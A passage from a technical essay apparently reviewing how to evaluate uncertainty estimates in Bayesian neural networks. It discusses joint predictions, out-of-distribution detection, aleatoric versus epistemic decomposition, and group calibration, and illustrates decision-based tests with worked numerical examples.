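The deep ensemble performed almost no better than a single network. Adding prior functions to the ensemble, a small change, helped a great deal. Each member's output is then the sum of a trained network and a fixed random one. Training makes the sum fit the data, but the random parts still differ away from the data, so the members' predictions vary more where there is less data. The best method on ten labels had a slightly worse ECE than the single network, so choosing between them by ECE would have favored the single network.

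The test favours Bayesian methods in one respect, because the generating networks have the same architecture as the trained ones. But Osband and colleagues found that the ranking on ten labels held when they changed the activation function or the width of the generating network. They tuned the methods on a mixture of the two losses rather than on ECE, which may partly explain why no method improved calibration.

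The test is harder to scale up than it looks. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, explain why with a bag of many different coins. If we draw ten coins at random from 1,000 types, the chance of drawing any type twice is about 4%, so the earlier tosses almost never help to predict a later one. Random photographs have the same problem. In a simple logistic regression with five or more input dimensions, even 10,000 random inputs weren't enough to make the scores of the ideal forecaster and one that always predicts 0.5 differ by a factor of two.

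To fix this, they draw two inputs at random and build a batch of ten by picking one of the two each time. Most batches then contain both inputs, with repeats, so a method scores better if it learns from the repeats and worse if it links unrelated labels. They applied this to ten real datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two-layer networks. After tuning, no method was significantly better than a single network at predicting one label, but the joint scores differed widely. The joint scores correlated at 0.94 with those on the artificial problems, though across only seven methods.

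The real-data version of the test favours a model that treats all its uncertainty as ignorance, because each test image comes with only one label. An image that appears five times in a batch has the same label all five times, even if it is a blurred photograph that people would label differently each time. Suppose the sampled networks give the correct label an average probability of 0.5. Five copies have a joint log score of −3.47 if every network gives it 0.5, but −0.74 if half give it 0.99 and half give it 0.01. This matters little where labels are clean, but it makes the score a poor measure of whether a model recognises noise.

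### Whether joint predictions matter in practice

Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022), in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference*, argue that neither the ordinary single-label loss nor the joint loss is always preferable. The single-label loss is the right measure of performance for a model that is trained once and then used unchanged. The joint loss matters when the model updates on new labels or helps to choose which data to collect. *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) likewise argues that most applications call for separate predictions, although in that paper the distinction between separate and joint predictions arises from a prior that depends on the inputs.

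On this view, the score used in the main experiments of 2020 and 2021 suits a classifier that never changes, but it is weak evidence of a BNN's ability to absorb new data by Bayes' rule, which is what distinguishes a BNN from a well-trained ensemble. In principle, a BNN can do this without retraining, by keeping its sampled networks and weighting each one by the probability it gave to the new labels.

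Kirsch and colleagues report that their first experiments, on MNIST with dropout as the approximate posterior, raise doubts about whether reweighting sampled networks as new labels arrive works with current methods in networks with many weights. One likely reason is that a few networks soon receive most of the weight. Suppose one of 100 equally weighted networks gives each new label a probability of 0.9, while the others give 0.8. After 50 labels, that network has 78% of the total weight. The averaged prediction is then close to that of a single network, and the right posterior may lie in a region that none of the 100 samples covers.

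### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain labels

Epistemic uncertainty should be higher on unfamiliar inputs, so detection seems to test it more directly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) reject the whole approach in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Their criticism is notable because one of them, Andrew Gordon Wilson, also co-wrote the HMC study and is a leading advocate of BNNs.

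A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its labels is correct, not whether the input comes from the same source as the training data. It can be uncertain about a blurred photograph from the test set, which comes from that source but is hard to label. A cat-dog classifier can also be confident about a photograph of an airplane, if the photograph happens to have the features that the classifier uses to recognise dogs.

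Li and colleagues show on ImageNet that networks can be uncertain about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, which human annotators have recorded. Networks were much less certain about these photographs than about other familiar ones, and AUROC fell to about 0.6 when the task was to separate them from photographs of classes outside ImageNet. The networks were also as confident on images of striped textures as on familiar images, so detection was close to chance. Across 14 models, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

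Measuring distance between hidden-layer values has a similar flaw, because training doesn't push a network to learn features that don't help with its own classes. A network that Li and colleagues trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same hidden-layer values as cats, and the Mahalanobis detector separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. They also trained a linear classifier on the hidden-layer values of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do, and its error was above 5% even with a very large pretrained model. They call this error irreducible, and it is for a linear classifier on the last hidden layer, but a curved boundary or an earlier layer might do better.

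They also argue against BNNs because a detector that relies on epistemic uncertainty gets worse with more data. As familiar data accumulate, the posterior contracts and epistemic uncertainty falls, even though unfamiliar inputs can still occur. They demonstrate this with a last-layer Laplace approximation on a three-class problem. Its detection performance falls towards that of a single network as the training set grows.

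The formula for an uncertain last layer reproduces the effect. Suppose a cat-dog classifier assigns an image of an airplane a mean logit of 4 for "dog". After 100 training images, the logit's variance is 16 and the averaged confidence is 0.81. If the variance falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data, it is 0.16 after 10,000 images, and the confidence is 0.98, the same as for a single network.

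The posterior contracts like this only in directions that the familiar data constrain. More training images don't narrow the posterior over weights on pixels that are always black, and more photographs of indoor cats don't settle whether shape or background matters. Li and colleagues' example uses a small set of weights on top of fixed features, where the data constrain nearly everything that affects the output. A BNN with uncertainty in all its layers could remain uncertain about some unfamiliar inputs however much familiar data it was trained on, but it would still miss those that differ from the training data only in ways the network ignores.

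A detector can also be useful in practice without answering exactly the right question. HMC's AUROC of 0.881 on house numbers is far above chance, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that extensive pretraining generally improves detection. Their strongest point is that a better estimate of epistemic uncertainty can result in a lower AUROC. In their three-class example, the posterior contracted just as Bayes' rule requires, and detection got worse.

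They also question whether users want a model to flag inputs that differ only in style. They report that a language model with 96.3% accuracy on one dataset of sentence pairs left more than 95% of the pairs from another dataset unflagged. But the two datasets pose the same task with the same three labels, so a good model should answer most of those pairs rather than reject them. Training a model for detection can also make it less accurate on such inputs. A network that Li and colleagues trained with outlier exposure lost more than 10% in accuracy on images with changed style or quality.

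### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

If neither ordinary scores nor detection measures epistemic uncertainty, the usual formula is another candidate. It splits the entropy of the average prediction into the networks' average entropy (aleatoric) and their mutual information (epistemic). These parts add up to the total for any set of networks, so the sum is no evidence that the formula separates the two kinds of uncertainty correctly.

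The division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts depends on choices unrelated to the photograph, such as the posterior's temperature. Suppose the posterior for one photograph's logit has mean zero and standard deviation 2, and we approximate it with two networks whose logits are one standard deviation above and below the mean. They give "cat" probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The average is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693, of which 0.365 counts as aleatoric and 0.328 as epistemic. If we cool the posterior to T = 1/16, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 and the two probabilities become 0.62 and 0.38. The average is still 0.5, but now 0.663 counts as aleatoric and only 0.030 as epistemic, even though the photograph is no noisier than before.

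Log-likelihood and ECE use only the average, so for this photograph they are the same at both temperatures. A researcher who tuned T on either score could change the epistemic estimate tenfold without noticing. An approximation that stays near one solution has a similar effect because it leaves out the disagreement with networks in other regions.

The aleatoric and epistemic estimates need separate checks. To check the aleatoric estimate, ten people could label each photograph independently. If five choose "cat" and five choose "dog", the estimate should be close to 0.693. To check the epistemic estimate, one could add relevant training data and see whether the estimate falls where the new data are informative and does not change elsewhere. Standard benchmarks with one label per image are poorly suited to either check.

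*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025) objects that model averaging smooths out the uncertainty present in the individual networks. It instead keeps the separate predictions and converts them into a credal set, a set of plausible probability distributions. If two networks both give "cat" 0.5, the set is a single point. If they give 0.99 and 0.01, the average is still 0.5, but the set ranges from 0.01 to 0.99. The set therefore preserves the difference between agreement and disagreement, but researchers still have to decide how to score it against a single label. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) observes that no common evaluation setting yet exists for the different kinds of prediction that uncertainty-aware models make.

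### Errors that cancel between groups

If future inputs resemble the test set, good calibration on that set lets a user predict the total number of errors. A hospital, for example, could predict how many scans a classifier will get wrong each month. But the classifier's confidence could still be too high or too low for a particular kind of scan.

Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.85 on all of 1,000 scans, 900 from an old scanner and 100 from a new one.

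| Scanner | Scans | Confidence | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 900 | 0.85 | 783 | 0.87 |
| New | 100 | 0.85 | 67 | 0.67 |
| Both | 1,000 | 0.85 | 850 | 0.85 |

The ECE is zero for any choice of bins, because every scan has the same confidence and that confidence matches the average accuracy. On the new scanner, however, the classifier is overconfident by 0.18. Temperature scaling on all the scans would not change the confidence, since it is already right on average.

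Averaging over a posterior helps only if the sampled networks disagree more on the new scans. They may well do so if those scans contain patterns that the training data left undetermined. If the networks all make the same mistake, perhaps because the training data included mislabelled scans from the new machine, the average will make it too.

Checking calibration separately for every group gives noisy results when the groups are small. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated at a confidence of 0.80 and is tested on 20 groups of 50 scans, at least one group will show a gap of 0.10 or more between confidence and accuracy by chance in nine out of ten such tests. It helps to choose a few groups in advance and collect enough labels for each.

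The same problem arises when a model makes many predictions about a single image. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) tests a network that samples several predictions for the hidden patches of an image, though it isn't a BNN. The paper reports that rescaling all the uncertainties by one number cut the calibration error from 0.180 to 0.068. Uncertainty and error had a rank correlation of 0.327 over patches pooled from all images, but the average correlation within a single image was only 0.161. Rescaling can't change the order of the uncertainties, so the improvement in calibration made the model no better at locating its errors.

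*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) is about networks that stand in for engineering simulations. It treats calibration, locating errors, detecting unfamiliar cases and supporting decisions as separate properties. An engineer needs to know which part of a component has an unreliable stress estimate, and a good average score over the whole component doesn't show that.

### Abstaining, labelling and choosing actions

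One way to avoid over-reading a score is to test the decisions that the uncertainty is used for, which can reveal faults that ECE misses. Suppose the hospital can send any scan to a specialist at a cost of 1, and an undetected error costs 5. Keeping a scan then costs less on average if its probability of error is below 0.20. At a stated confidence of 0.85, this rule keeps all 1,000 scans, and the 150 errors cost 750. Sending every scan from the new scanner to the specialist would cost 100, and the errors on the old scanner would cost 585, for a lower total of 685.

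The right test depends on how the user decides when to abstain. If a specialist can review exactly 100 scans a day, only the order of the confidences matters, and a badly calibrated network may do as well as a calibrated one. If the user abstains whenever confidence falls below a threshold set by fixed penalties, calibration matters too. A fair comparison between a BNN and an SGD-trained network would apply the same temperature scaling and penalties to both, then count the errors that remain after abstention.

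Choosing which data to label tests epistemic uncertainty more directly. A standard method picks the inputs with the highest mutual information, because their labels should give the most information about the weights. Choosing a batch this way requires joint predictions. If half the networks give "cat" 0.99 and half 0.01 on some photograph, its mutual information is 0.637. An exact copy of the photograph has the same value, so a method that scores inputs one at a time would select both. The mutual information of the pair is only 0.678, so the second label adds almost nothing.

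Kirsch and colleagues propose using this task as a benchmark for BNNs, where the model updates by Bayes' rule between labels instead of retraining. The test is demanding because poor joint predictions lead to poor choices and poor updates. Their first experiments raised doubts that also apply here.

The Neural Testbed includes a test in which a program repeatedly chooses among 1,000 actions. Each action is described by 50 numbers, and a hidden random network determines how often it earns a reward. At every step the program draws one network from its approximate posterior, takes the action with the highest predicted reward under that network, and learns from the result. This procedure, known as Thompson sampling, leads the program to try uncertain actions because some sampled networks predict high rewards for them. A program with a single SGD-trained network has no other networks to sample,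 so it always takes the action with the highest current prediction and may never try one that is actually better.

After 50,000 steps, the reward that a method had missed correlated strongly with its joint score on the testbed, but not significantly with its single-label score. Methods with good joint predictions, such as the ensemble with prior functions, made better decisions than the others. Osband had earlier helped develop the ensemble method, so an independent replication would be useful. Stochastic-gradient MCMC had the best joint score, but the researchers left it out of this test because it needed several orders of magnitude too much computation.
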